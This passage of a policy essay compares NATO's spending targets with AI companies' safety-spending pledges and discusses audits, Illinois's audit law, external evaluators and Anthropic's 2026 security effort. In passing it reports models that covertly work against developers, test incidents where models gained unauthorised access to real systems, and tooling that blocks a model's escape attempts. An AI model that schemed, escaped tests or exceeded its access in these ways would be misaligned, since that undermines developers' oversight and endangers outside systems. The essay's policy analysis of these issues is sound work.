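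NATO has never attached a penalty to its pledges. For a company that misses its pledge, the most useful consequence may be a duty to make up the shortfall. Under the narrow definition, the invented company would owe 1.2 billion dollars on top of the next year's amount. This duty would make it harder to postpone all spending to the final year, as OpenAI's pledge allows, because unpaid amounts would accumulate in public.

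The pledge should also include at least one measure of results that does not depend on spending. For example, outside testers could attack the safeguards of each model as customers receive it and publish how many attacks succeed. A developer that spent 20 percent but failed this test would have kept only the financial part of its pledge.

The most important of these clauses are the definition of eligible work and the audit of actual spending. NATO wrote the percentage and the deadline into its texts without much trouble, but in 2026 the accounts of actual spending reduced the number of allies at two percent from 31 to 28.

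### Who could do the audit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like a promising start. President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or testing method.

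The companies have since accepted deadlines much shorter than any NATO has set for defence spending. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by that date.

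The auditors, however, check whether the controls work, not what the company spends. Their independence is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them, or agree to examine so little that it finds nothing. Desai is right about this gap, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

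Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained very large models must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require audits, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

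The Illinois law's audit requirement does not mention spending shares, but it might cover a spending pledge indirectly. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and an auditor checks whether it has done so. If a company included a spending pledge in its framework, the auditor would arguably have to check that too, and a materially false statement about compliance would break the law unless the company had made it reasonably and in good faith. No court has considered this reading, which also gives a cautious company a good reason to leave the spending figure out of its framework.

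Two other features limit what the law could do for a spending pledge. Developers may redact trade secrets, which could well include a research budget, and the state receives the redacted copy. The fines are also small. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum at 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. The larger fine is 0.25 percent of the invented company's 1.2 billion dollar shortfall.

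The nearest American equivalent to NATO's staff would be a government body that checked every developer in the same way. The United States has a small one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Because it would also make it easier for politicians to suppress awkward findings, the centre is a poor candidate for the role for now.

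Specialist evaluators have better access. In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will examine its systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo, for instance, will look for models that covertly work against their developers and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. None of the four is assigned to check budgets. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit come closer to doing so, since they are to monitor the company's figures on its own research, including the share of compute used for safety.

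None of these bodies could audit a spending pledge well alone. Accountants can certify a total and check invoices, but they would struggle to tell safety research from product work. Technical evaluators can judge a project's purpose but have little experience of auditing accounts. Desai similarly argues that AI assessments in general need both kinds of expertise.

The obvious answer would be a joint team, preferably one that the developers do not choose. Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois law lets the state charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering it. Legislators could use the same method to fund one auditor for all the developers. That would be closer to NATO's arrangement than six companies each hiring their own.

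### Demanding a percentage, or demanding results

Christie's article on NATO makes the best published case for a percentage target. He argues that two percent measures national effort, because a government must give up something else to meet it.

His argument about effort applies well to AI research. Nobody can honestly promise to solve alignment by a certain date, but a chief executive can promise chips and staff. A percentage target also protects work on dangers that nobody can test for yet. A company that pays only for what tests require will neglect those dangers, and the chance to benefit from others' work gives it a further reason to do so.

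His claim that the figures are hard to fudge applies less well to AI safety spending, because it relies on a shared definition and official GDP data, and AI has neither. Even with NATO's definition, three governments reported shares that the alliance later lowered. A company could also spend a fifth of its budget on well-defined safety research and still release a dangerous model, since spending figures do not measure what the research achieved or whether managers acted on it.

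The case for demanding results or limits instead rests mainly on this last point. People outside the company care much more about whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon than about what the company paid to find out. A limit such as "do not release a model that crosses this threshold without these safeguards" applies directly to the danger. It also leaves the company free to find the cheapest way of complying and does not reward waste.

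Current policy mostly takes this approach. The Illinois law requires developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how they will reduce the risks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The researchers who asked in 2023 for a third of research budgets to go to safety wanted limits alongside this spending. VentureBeat reported that they also called for regulator access to models before release, legal liability for foreseeable harm, and powers to license or pause development.

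Limits have not proved more durable than spending pledges, however. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its latest grades for AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. The institute is a campaigning group that has long argued for drastic action on AI, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. But anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' published commitments with earlier versions.

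Results can also be hard to check. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found a weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked. A spending figure would not have solved this, but a limit on release also does little if testers cannot examine the model that customers get.

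Limits on releasing dangerous models should probably come first, with a minimum spending percentage to support them. Spending heavily on a model's safety does not justify releasing it if it is still dangerous. A minimum share is more useful for research whose results are years away, because there is nothing yet to test. NATO's equipment guideline worked well partly because it covered a narrow category of spending, and a minimum only for long-term safety research would have the same advantage.

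### Do events move more resources than numbers?

The invasion of Ukraine raised NATO defence budgets more in two years than the Wales pledge had in seven. Anthropic is a smaller comparable case, as it had made no percentage pledge. In 2026 it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

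Anthropic disclosed the transfer on 31 August, in a post that also discussed incidents where its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. But the effort began in early April, well before the company reported those incidents on 30 July. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

Anthropic gives other reasons for the transfer. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing faster than its defences. The company was therefore responding to a threat it saw coming, and one aimed partly at itself. This resembles Poland's rearmament more than a belated response to a disaster. It also fits the idea that an organisation pays more readily for protection that benefits it directly.

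Anthropic responded to the incidents by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on them. It also built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, and asked its testing partners to follow stricter rules.

A spending pledge would have counted little of this. If each engineer costs 1 million dollars a year, three months' work by 150 of them costs about 38 million dollars. That is under 0.4 percent of the invented company's research budget, and it would not count at all towards a pledge set as a share of compute. Delaying features and pausing training also lose a company time and sales, but no one records those losses as safety spending. A developer that stopped a dangerous training run might report a smaller share of spending on safety than one that carried on and hired more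 monitors.

The case therefore gives some support to the view that threats shift resources faster than numerical targets do. However, it is one company's account of its own conduct, and because Anthropic had no percentage to meet, the case cannot show what a pledge would have added. NATO's experience suggests that a target can matter once someone is willing to use it to press others. In 2025, American pressure brought a group of reluctant governments to almost exactly two percent, and without that figure it would have been harder to say how much they were expected to spend.

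Relying on events also has a drawback, because organisations tend to prepare for the dangers they have already noticed. Anthropic admits that its spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and the incidents it reported in July happened in such evaluations.
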